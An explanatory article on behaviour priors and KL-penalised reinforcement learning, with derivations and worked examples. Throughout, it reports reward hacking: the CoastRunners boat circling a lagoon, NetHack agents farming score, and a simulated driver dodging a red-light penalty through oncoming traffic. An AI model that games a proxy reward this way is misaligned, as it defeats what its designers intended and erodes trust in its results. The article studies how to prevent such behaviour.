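# Behaviour priors in reinforcement learning: keeping an agent near intended behaviour while it learns from reward

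## What a behaviour prior is and what it is for

In reinforcement learning, a behaviour prior is a model of how to act that researchers fit to recorded behaviour and then use to guide or restrain an agent while it learns from reward. The recordings may show people driving or steering a robot arm by remote control, or experts answering questions. During training, the agent searches for whatever earns the most reward, and the prior pulls it back towards the recorded behaviour. This can shorten training, and it can keep the agent near the behaviour its designers intended when the reward describes that behaviour badly. The drawback is that a good solution nobody recorded may be as far from the prior as a bad one.

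### Reward, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent (such as a program that steers a car or plays a game) is in some situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their builders, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. It is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of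 an immediate one.

This procedure does not refer to what the designers intended. A true reward would score exactly what they want, but the reward they can write down and compute at every step is nearly always a proxy reward, which only partly matches the true one. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to some goals occurring too rarely to learn from and others, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, being hard to describe exactly.

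In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Success is easy to detect but almost impossible to reach by accident, so an agent rewarded only for this gets no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also rises with killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that learned from the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a proxy reward, here the score, in ways that lower the true reward.

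Suppose, for example, that a driving simulator gives an agent +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that the agent may well learn to arrive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because none of these reduces its reward.

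The obvious remedy is to add terms to the reward. This helps up to a point, but the added terms can have loopholes too. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated drivers on eight reward terms, including a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. On their map the stop line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, and their policy sometimes avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for roughly 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected by hand. The others arose because the training and test simulators differed on what counts as a violation. An earlier system with, to their knowledge, a very similar reward had hardly any red-light violations, which suggests that it is hard to predict from the reward alone which loopholes an agent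 will find.

Human drivers seldom avoid a red light by driving through oncoming traffic or drive to work in reverse. A log of ordinary driving reflects these habits even though nobody wrote them down as rules.

### From recordings to a prior

Offline data is behaviour recorded before training starts, such as human demonstrations, driving logs and past runs of other controllers. The simplest way to use it is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning. For each recorded situation, cloning raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. *Keep Doing What Worked* (Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues, 2020) writes this as maximising the summed log-probability of the recorded actions. If drivers braked at 95 of 100 similar amber lights, a well-fitted clone brakes at such lights with a probability of about 0.95. Cloning uses no reward,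 so it cannot lead to reward hacking.

However, cloning alone gives an agent evidence only about situations that the recorded people got into. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one driving model in one illustrated case, starting near the edge of the road, where only a slow and careful turn keeps the car on it. The cloned version steered too little and drifted off. The version trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, playing against copies of itself, slowed down and returned to its lane. Expert drivers rarely get so close to the edge, so their logs contain few examples of recovering, while an agent that learns by trial and error gets into such positions often. Some of the recorded behaviour may also be bad. Siegel and colleagues worked with data from several tasks at once, where some of the behaviour was actively harmful for the task at hand.

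Designers therefore train the agent on reward, which lets it practise recovering from its own mistakes, and use the cloned policy as a behaviour prior. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use the term more broadly, to cover hand-written as well as learned knowledge about good solutions. When the concern is a flawed reward, the relevant meaning is the narrower one of a policy learned from offline data.

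Offline knowledge can do three different jobs in training, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, separate as follows.

- **Starting point.** The agent begins with the cloned policy instead of random behaviour. The Go program AlphaGo began this way, with a network fitted to the moves of expert players, which its developers then improved through games against itself.
- **Reference.** The objective itself changes, so that the agent loses reward for moving away from the prior.
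- **Extra data.** The recordings stay in the pool of experience from which the agent learns, next to its own trials.

The job depends on the algorithm and not on the data, since one and the same driving log could serve in all three ways. None of the jobs is safe to assign by default. When Ma and colleagues switched each one on and off in controlled experiments, they found for every job a task where it helped and another where it hurt. (Their test of the reference job penalised departures in the agent's estimates of value, rather than in its actions.)

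Using the prior as a reference matters most for keeping behaviour as intended, because only this use changes the objective the agent maximises. A CoastRunners agent that started as a clone of a human racer could still learn to circle in the lagoon. Ma and colleagues note that a strong starting point can bias later learning, but no term in the objective holds the agent there. Extra recordings of races run as intended would give the agent better evidence about racing, but circling in the lagoon would still score higher. A reference penalises that behaviour throughout training.

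A behaviour prior in this role is a reference policy, which papers also call an "anchor" or "base policy". The usual measure of departure from it is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another in nats (units of natural logarithm) and is zero when the two are identical. The pull strength, a coefficient α, sets the reward penalty per nat of departure.

### Faster learning or intended behaviour

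Tirumala and colleagues say that prior knowledge can accelerate learning and can also constrain solutions to have useful properties. Much of the literature is about the first benefit. An agent that starts without prior knowledge wastes many trials on hopeless actions, and a prior narrows the search. The second benefit is the one that matters for reward hacking, and a method that is excellent for one benefit can be useless for the other.

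*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prior that can speed up learning without keeping the agent near intended behaviour. The researchers object that a prior learned from a fixed set of recordings can be no better than the recordings, so they use none. Their algorithm trains a generative model on the agent's own recent experience and tilts it towards actions with a high estimated value. In each situation the model proposes several actions, the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimate, and the agent's policy moves towards it. On simulated robot and control benchmarks, this method learned faster and more stably than the standard algorithms they compared it with. But the estimates are of future proxy reward, so in CoastRunners such a prior would soon steer the agent towards the lagoon. Because the method uses no human behaviour,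 nothing ties the prior to what anyone intended, and it would speed up reward hacking if the reward were flawed.

Some algorithms reset the reference to, or near, the agent's latest policy after every round of training, so that no single update changes the policy too much. This makes training steadier, but Tirumala and colleagues observe that it doesn't necessarily constrain the final solution. Over enough rounds, the reference can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

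A frozen clone of human behaviour, such as the one Cornelisse and colleagues use for their drivers, continues to reflect the people in the recordings, but it also pulls the agent toward those people's faults. Siegel and colleagues warn that a plain clone may prevent a policy from improving on its data. They instead fit the prior mainly to the stretches of the recordings that did better than the agent's current policy, as measured by the task's reward. This discards bad demonstrations when the reward is right, but a wrong reward may lead it to discard good ones.

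A claim that a behaviour prior "works" therefore has to be checked against the measure used. Benchmarks in this field mostly score an agent by the same reward that trained it, and such results are evidence only about learning speed and final score.

### Where the idea came from

The penalty was in use before priors were fitted to recordings. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, described a controller acting on a system that has default dynamics, the way it would evolve if left alone. The controller may change the probability of each next state, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the changed and the default probabilities. This particular penalty is attractive because it makes the equation for optimal behaviour linear. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) gives the solution as the free dynamics multiplied by exponentiated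 costs and then normalised. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces this line of work, known as KL control, to Todorov and Kappen. KL control used the system's uncontrolled motion as the reference. Another branch of research used a uniform distribution over actions, which only keeps an agent's choices varied. Learned references came with multi-task training. In 2017 Teh and colleagues trained one policy per task together with a shared prior that had no information about which task was under way, and in 2019 Galashov and colleagues called such a prior a default policy. The best possible default policy behaves like somebody who picks a task at random and then does it well. The present name comes from two 2020 papers led from DeepMind, in which Siegel and colleagues wrote of "behavior modelling priors" fitted to recordings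 and Tirumala and colleagues wrote of "behavior priors".

### Useful and harmful departures look alike

A behaviour prior contains information about how often people did something, but not about whether doing something else would be better or worse. This is the central difficulty with the method. An example comes from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Google, whose subsidiary DeepMind built the program, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn early to place on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo placed it on the fifth. It helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

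If the prior gives the move that estimated probability of 1 in 10,000, an agent that always makes it is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, away from the prior in that position. If a log of human driving gives the same probability to swinging into the oncoming lane at a red light, an agent that always does so is also 9.2 nats away. Both agents receive the same penalty, even though the first has made a discovery and the second is exploiting a loophole. The true reward would distinguish them, but the prior is needed only because that reward is missing from training.

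Poker is a less comfortable example, because expert players were wrong about one kind of bet. Libratus, the program that beat leading professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet its whole stack on a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalled that top players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with really bad play. A policy cloned from expert play in those years would have given these bets very little probability, and the experts would have agreed with that. High-stakes players have since adopted them.

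Dharna and colleagues argue that one optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. If so, the pull towards the prior cannot suppress exploits without also suppressing breakthroughs, and how far to trust the prior depends on how far one can trust the reward. Ma and colleagues report that in language models, removing the penalty for departing from the prior improves reasoning where a program can verify the answers, but the penalty remains essential where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. These findings can guide a whole project, but they help little in judging a single surprising action, and human judgement at the time may not settle the question either. For example, David Silver of DeepMind says that when AlphaGo played its 37th move, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake.

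## How a penalty for leaving the prior shapes the policy

Two equally rare actions incur the same penalty, but what the agent finally does depends on the reward as well. For the usual penalty, a short formula gives the policy that results. Write π for the agent's policy, π₀ for the prior, s for a situation and a for an action. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, set out the standard objective. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum, over a run, of

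r(s, a) − α · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)).

Here KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the actions the agent takes. At α = 0 the agent pursues reward alone, and as α grows without bound its policy approaches the prior. Papers also write the coefficient as β or λ, and some use these letters for its inverse, so a larger number means a weaker penalty.

### The solution for one decision

With a single decision to make, s can drop out of the notation. The problem is to find probabilities π(a) that add up to one and maximise Σ π(a)r(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the answer with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook device for maximising under a constraint. Add the term λ(Σ π(a) − 1), differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

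r(a) − α(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(a) gives log π₀(a) + r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials and rescaling then gives

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) · exp(r(b)/α).

The best policy, π\*, is therefore the prior with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/α) and then divided by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Many papers call this a tilted prior, and physicists call the same expression the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) rearrange the objective into α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π\*), which shows that π\* is a maximum and not just a point where the derivative is zero. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π\*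 is the one best policy. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula for π\* independently of the older work in control.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves the ratio of their prior probabilities times exp(reward difference/α). Two actions with equal reward therefore keep the ratio they had under the prior, whatever α is. GX-Chen and colleagues describe α = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the prior and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the other.

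If one of two actions has a higher reward but is rarer under the prior, the two are equally likely under the trained policy at exactly one α, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log prior probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a policy over 100 tokens with two rewarded peaks, a common one with reward 0.75 and a rarer one with reward 1.0. The formula gives equal probabilities at an α of about 0.132. After training, the common peak had the higher probability at α = 0.15 and the rare one at α = 0.10, as predicted.

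Training does not always reach this optimum. The same researchers rewarded a small language model equally for printing "1" or "2". The two answers should have kept their original ratio according to the formula. All but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually the "1" that the model had favoured from the start.

### An improvement and a hack under the same pull

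Suppose that an agent has three possible actions. The usual act has a prior probability of 0.90, a real improvement has 0.099 and a hack has 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and −5. Training uses only the proxy rewards. At α = 1 the three products of prior and exponential are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.446, 0.099 × e² = 0.732 and 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148. They add up to 3.326, so the hack gets 0.148/3.326, or 4.5%. The same calculation for other values of α gives this table:

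| α | Usual act | Improvement | Hack | KL from prior (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prior alone | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 2.35 | 85.1% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 0.014 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.022 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 | 3.74 | −2.72 |

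The proxy reward rises from each row of the table to the next. The true reward peaks near α = 2.35 at 1.112, only 0.019 above the prior's 1.093, although an agent that always chose the improvement would get 2. Compared with the prior, the policy at the peak gains about 0.044 in true reward by choosing the improvement more often and loses about 0.025 by choosing the hack more often. Designers would need to know the true rewards to locate this peak, so choosing α is a separate problem.

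The gain is so small because the same α scales both departures. Relative to the usual act, the tilt multiplies the odds of the improvement by exp(1/α) and those of the hack by exp(4/α), so the hack's factor is always the fourth power of the improvement's. At α = 0.5 the factors are 7.4 and 2,981. As α falls, the hack becomes more probable than the improvement at α = 0.65 and more probable than the usual act at 0.59. The improvement becomes as probable as the usual act only at 0.45, where the hack already has a probability of 79%. The improvement is not the most probable action at any α, and its probability never exceeds 26%.

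The penalty's effect depends on how much extra proxy reward an action brings per nat of rarity. The hack is ln 900 = 6.8 nats rarer than the usual act and brings 4 more proxy reward, or 0.59 per nat. The improvement is 2.2 nats rarer and brings 1 more, or 0.45 per nat. If the improvement were worth 3 in both rewards, it would bring 0.91 per nat, and an α near 0.9 would raise the expected true reward from 1.19 to 1.69. A penalty can therefore help when good departures are fairly common in the recordings and well rewarded, and hacks are very rare or only slightly overrated by the proxy.

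Checking the proxy beforehand may not show which case applies. A sample of 100 actions from this prior has a 90% chance of containing no hack, and the proxy's average error under the prior is only 0.01. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar model in which the prior produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of γ (here a reward margin, not a discount), while good outputs have a reward of 0 under both. The mean squared error under the prior is ε(1 + γ)², which is 0.004 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. Even so, bad outputs make up half of what the tilted policy produces once α falls to γ/ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.145 with these numbers.

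Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. They state a theorem, which covers the tilted prior, that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, its expected value either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as the pull weakens. That seems too general. For example, four actions could have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, prior probabilities in the proportions 1, e⁻⁵, e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁴⁵, and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. The expected true reward is then 0.99 at α = 0.1, 0.01 at α = 0.05 and 0.99 again at α = 0.033. A single peak, as in the table, is plausible when the proxy is wrong only at its highest values, but guaranteeing one requires an assumption about how the two rewards are related.

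### An action with prior probability zero

If the example had a fourth action with prior probability zero and a reward of one million by both measures, its tilted probability would be 0 × exp(1,000,000/α), which is zero for every α above zero. The objective gives the same result, because putting any probability on this action would make the KL divergence infinite, and no finite reward can offset that. Tirumala and colleagues note that the agent never samples runs outside the prior's support, the set of actions to which the prior gives more than zero probability. An agent that follows the optimal policy would therefore never observe the fourth action's reward.

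Enough reward can make up for a very low prior probability, but not for a probability of zero. Each tenfold drop in prior probability raises the reward needed to compensate by α ln 10, or about 2.3α. At α = 1, an action with a prior probability of one in a billion would tie with the usual action if its reward were 21.6. Priors for continuous actions, such as steering angles, are often bell curves, which never quite reach zero. But Rudner and colleagues show that the penalty for a given deviation grows with the inverse square of the curve's width, so a very narrow prior can in practice exclude an action almost as firmly as a prior probability of zero would.

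### Many steps

When a task takes several steps, an action also affects which situations the agent faces later. The formula still holds if the reward is replaced by the long-run action value Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in situation s plus the discounted value of what follows. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, spell out that this value must also count future penalties. An action is therefore worth less if it leads to situations where the agent has to keep departing from the prior.

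*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the many-step solution by working backwards. At the last step nothing follows, so Q is just the reward and the one-decision formula applies. The solution there fixes how much it is worth to reach that step, which gives Q for the step before, and so on back to the start. The value of a situation, as *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) gives it, is

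V(s) = α log Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α),

and the policy is π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). V is the α log Z of the single decision. With a strong pull it is close to the average of Q under the prior, and with a weak one it approaches the highest Q that the prior allows. For the three actions above at α = 1 it is 1.20, between the prior's average of 1.10 and the maximum of 5.

A small flaw in the reward can matter a lot over a long run. Suppose an action with a prior probability of 0.001 takes a boat into a lagoon where every later step earns 0.04 more than racing does, and that steering from target to target is likely under the prior once the boat is there. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the extra rewards add up to about 4, the same as the hack's advantage over the usual act. The agent incurs a large penalty only for the turn into the lagoon, but it collects the extra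 reward for the rest of the run.

If the environment adds no randomness and rewards are not discounted, the one-decision formula also applies to whole runs. The probability of a run is its probability under the prior times exp(total reward/α), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A language model writing an answer is such a case, because each new situation is the text so far plus the latest token.

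### The two orders of KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The objective so far uses the policy-to-prior order, KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages log(π/π₀) over what the agent does. It makes the agent avoid whatever the prior excludes, but does not require it to do everything the prior does. For a policy that always chose the improvement in the example, this divergence would be 2.3 nats. The prior-to-policy order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages log(π₀/π) over what the prior does. It is infinite for the same policy, because that policy never performs the usual act. An agent under this penalty must keep some probability on everything the prior does, including the hack that the prior performs one time in a thousand.

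Most papers call the policy-to-prior order "reverse KL" and the prior-to-policy order "forward KL". *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of chess programs, uses the prior-to-policy order so that the learning program keeps trying all the moves to which its prior gives high probability. The study also notes that this order barely penalizes the policy for adding probability where the prior's probability is small.

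That is dangerous if the rare action is a hack. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for the prior-to-policy penalty as

π(a) = α · π₀(a) / (Λ − r(a)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-action example at α = 1, the usual act gets 22%, the improvement 3% and the hack 74%, compared with 4.5% for the hack under the policy-to-prior penalty. (The same α does not mean the same strictness in both orders, and at α = 4 the prior-to-policy penalty holds the hack to 2%.) The penalty obliges the agent to keep some of the usual behaviour but hardly resists a new use for the remaining probability.

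Under the prior-to-policy order, the policy can even give probability to an action whose prior probability is zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this requires the action to have a higher reward than every action in the prior's support, and the pull toward the prior to be weak enough to leave some probability for it. If the fourth action has a reward of 6 and α = 1, it gets 79% of the probability and the three original actions share about 21%. The prior-to-policy order therefore allows discoveries that the policy-to-prior order rules out, but it also allows hacks that nobody has recorded.

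GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible policy trained on reward can have one peak or several under either the policy-to-prior or the prior-to-policy order, depending on α, the rewards and the prior. The usual labels for the two orders therefore don't reliably apply to such policies. Many papers call the policy-to-prior order "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and the prior-to-policy order "mass-covering". These labels come from fitting a simple curve to a complicated one. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps sits on one hump under the first order and spreads across both under the second.

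Direct comparisons of the two orders in training are less common. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares them as ways to limit how far a language model moves from the version that generated its latest training samples. Averaging over the older version's outputs made learning steadier but gave lower final performance than averaging over the new version's. The older version is updated during training, so the result is only weak evidence about a frozen prior. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Tang and Munos suggesting that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, may have estimated the prior-to-policy divergence when its designers intended the policy-to-prior divergence. Some other measures of distance compare the situations that two policies reach as well as their actions.

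### A penalty or a fixed limit

Designers can also limit the divergence instead of penalising it, by maximising expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best policy under such a limit is again the tilted prior, with the strength of the tilt set so that the divergence equals Δ. In the worked example, a limit of 0.20 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with α = 1, and a limit of 3.96 nats gives the same policy as α = 0.5. Above ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats the limit has no effect, because the agent can then choose the hack every time. The trade-off in the table is therefore the same under a limit, except that the designer chooses a row by its KL value instead of its α.

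A fixed penalty weight α and a fixed limit on departure from the prior respond differently when rewards change. If designers multiply all proxy rewards by ten and leave α at 1, the agent behaves as it would have at α = 0.1 and nearly always chooses the hack. Under a limit of 0.20 nats, its policy stays the same. Across situations, a single α lets the agent depart furthest from the prior where the most proxy reward is at stake, whereas a separate limit for each situation allows the same departure everywhere, even where the prior needs no correction.

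A limit can also cover a whole run. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward is a sum of local terms, and the limit is proportional to the length of the text. The optimal distribution over texts again amounts to a step-by-step policy. At each step, the policy weights the prior's probability for the next token by the token's immediate reward and by how promising the continuations are. Far from the end of the text, this rule hardly changes from one step to the next.

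Yang and colleagues also prove that any method that stays within the limit and earns nearly as much proxy reward as the tilted prior must be close to the tilted prior. Switching to another algorithm that optimises the proxy equally well therefore does not remove the hack. A method that earns less proxy reward for the same divergence may earn more true reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the prior and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the three-action example with n = 10, it chooses the hack 1% of the time and the improvement 64%, for a true reward of 1.58 at a divergence of 0.89 nats. The tilted prior at the same divergence (α ≈ 0.71) earns more proxy reward, 1.96 against 1.68, but it chooses the hack 18% of the time and earns a true reward of only 0.20. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it would choose the same way whether the proxy rated the hack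 at 5 or 500. This advantage may not last in longer tasks. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that in their setting, if n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted prior shrinks to zero.

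## Why a fixed prior keeps the agent from behaviour it does not contain

An agent with a fixed behaviour prior can miss a better way of acting because the prior gives a necessary action zero probability, because the penalty for rare actions outweighs the gain in reward, or because the agent never tries the right actions and so never learns that they lead to more reward. These causes need different remedies. Lowering the pull strength α reduces the penalty for rare actions, but it cannot make an action available if the prior gives it zero probability, and it gives the agent no information about behaviour it has not tried.

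### Actions outside the support

An entropy bonus, a common extra reward for keeping choices varied, does not bring back an action with a prior probability of zero, as *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) shows. If the bonus has weight η, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a)^(α/(α+η)) · exp(r(a)/(α+η)). When η equals α, the exponent on the prior is one half, so a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 is treated as 1 in 100, but a probability of zero does not change.

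Neural networks that choose from a list of actions normally give each one at least a tiny probability. Exact zeros are more typical of a prior that copies recorded frequencies. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. Suppose the demonstrators take some action 5% of the time in a given situation, and the recordings contain 20 visits to it. The chance that none of the 20 shows the action is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the prior then rules out an action that the demonstrators do take. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, with too few recordings, at least half of all such priors exclude so much that no policy limited to the remaining actions comes close to the demonstrators' performance.

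To fix this, the researchers first add one imaginary observation of every action. With ten possible actions and 20 recorded visits to a state, an action nobody recorded there gets a probability of 1/30 instead of zero. They mix a little of this wider policy into the clone, which widens the clone mainly where recordings are few. For robots, whose actions are continuous, they add noise to the recorded actions where the data leave the right action uncertain. They then let each robot policy practise 1,000 times and pick the most promising of several sampled actions. The wider prior raised success from 59% to 74% on one simulated task and from 70% to 75% on another.

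A penalty in the prior-to-policy order allows actions outside the prior's support, but recorded data alone cannot show whether to take them. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that the data contain no rewards for such actions, so the best policy cannot be known without an assumption that links these actions to the recorded ones.

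### The price of a run of rare actions

Suppose a new technique needs ten particular actions in a row and the prior gives each of them 5%. Each action adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the divergence from the prior, so the whole sequence adds about 30 nats. At α = 0.1, that is a penalty of 3 units of reward.

The penalty acts almost like a threshold. If every other run earns the same reward and future rewards are not discounted, the optimal policy uses the technique 0.005% of the time when the technique earns 2 units more than the alternatives, 51% at 3 units and more than 99.99% at 4. A loophole that takes a single action with 5% probability under the prior, after which the prior's usual behaviour suffices, incurs a penalty of only 0.3 units at the same α. The penalty therefore favours a short exploit over a long unfamiliar technique, even if both earn the same proxy reward.

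Designers can remove the penalty on actions that are rare under the prior and still exclude those outside its support, meaning actions to which it gives zero probability. *ReFORM* (2026) proves that a limit on KL divergence is more restrictive than a constraint on support alone. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-only method in which the prior's probability for an action does not matter as long as it is above zero. The policy gives each supported action a probability proportional to exp(advantage/α), where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

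This would do more harm than good in the example with a usual act, an improvement and a hack. At α = 1, the hack's probability rises from 4.5% to 94% because it is no longer penalised for being rare under the prior, while the improvement's probability falls from 22% to 5%.

### Behaviour the agent never tries

An agent that starts as a copy of its prior and explores by sampling from it would try the ten-step technique about once in 10¹³ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, the first try would take more than 300 years on average. The calculation does not involve α, so the difficulty remains even if designers remove the penalty.

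*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) states the general rule that the time to a first reward grows exponentially with the number of precise actions needed. Rewarding each correct step would avoid this, because the agent would need about 20 tries per step, or a few hundred in all. But someone would have to know the steps, and every added reward is another proxy.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact to defend a method that confines a language model to actions that are likely under its reference, arguing that sampling would almost never reach any others.

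The chess experiment in *Beyond Search-Imitation* shows where such a limit can lie. The program started as a copy of its prior and played against itself for 2,000 training steps. On a set of 100,000 puzzles, the prior chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. Training with the prior-to-policy penalty corrected about 41% of these positions when the prior gave the solution a probability above 30%, but only about 4% when it gave 5 to 15%. Neither this penalty nor the policy-to-prior penalty corrected any of the 390 positions where the prior gave the solution less than 5%.

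When the penalty is computed from prior to policy, it barely discourages the program from giving a rare move more probability, so it is unlikely to explain the failures on moves with probabilities below 5%. A better explanation is that the program had too little practice with these moves, though a move at 4% also needs a larger increase in probability to become its first choice. Longer training might have recovered some of these moves.

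### How many successes training needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behaviour can be in the prior before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up. They used an artificial world where they controlled the prior. The agent plays text puzzles in which one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A key, for example, normally opens a locked chest four times out of five. But some locks have changed, and on those the key never works and the other tool, such as a hammer, always does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so the agent cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock.

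If 5% of locks have changed, an ideal player's belief that this one has changed rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer then has a 57% chance of working and the key has a 34% chance (0.43 × 0.8), so the player should switch to the hammer after the second failure.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, and these base models closely reproduced the player's habits. Where the scripted player switched in proportion to its belief, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Training on the reward for leaving the room changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The reward made the models more decisive in both directions, instead of simply strengthening the habit of using the key.

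To make the right action rare, the researchers had the scripted player keep trying the key in most games until it had failed four times. Switching to the hammer after two failures made up between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions, depending on the version of the training data. At 1 in 23, nine of ten training runs with 4 or 16 attempts per puzzle learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training in those runs also cut the hammer's already small probability under the base model by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. The standard recipe did not penalise leaving the prior, so such a penalty cannot explain these failures.

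Near the boundary, runs tended to learn everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine tested obstacles, 53 learned to do so on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Success on the other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching. An agent can therefore learn an action it has never tried if it has succeeded with something sufficiently similar.

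Before training, the researchers could predict which runs would succeed by calculating how many groups of attempts should include at least one success. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at the same puzzle and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If one attempt has probability q of switching in time and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such attempt with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding up this probability over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups. A run with an expected number of about 35 had a 50% chance of learning to switch on most obstacles. The chance was 10% when the expected number was 10, and 90% when it was 80.

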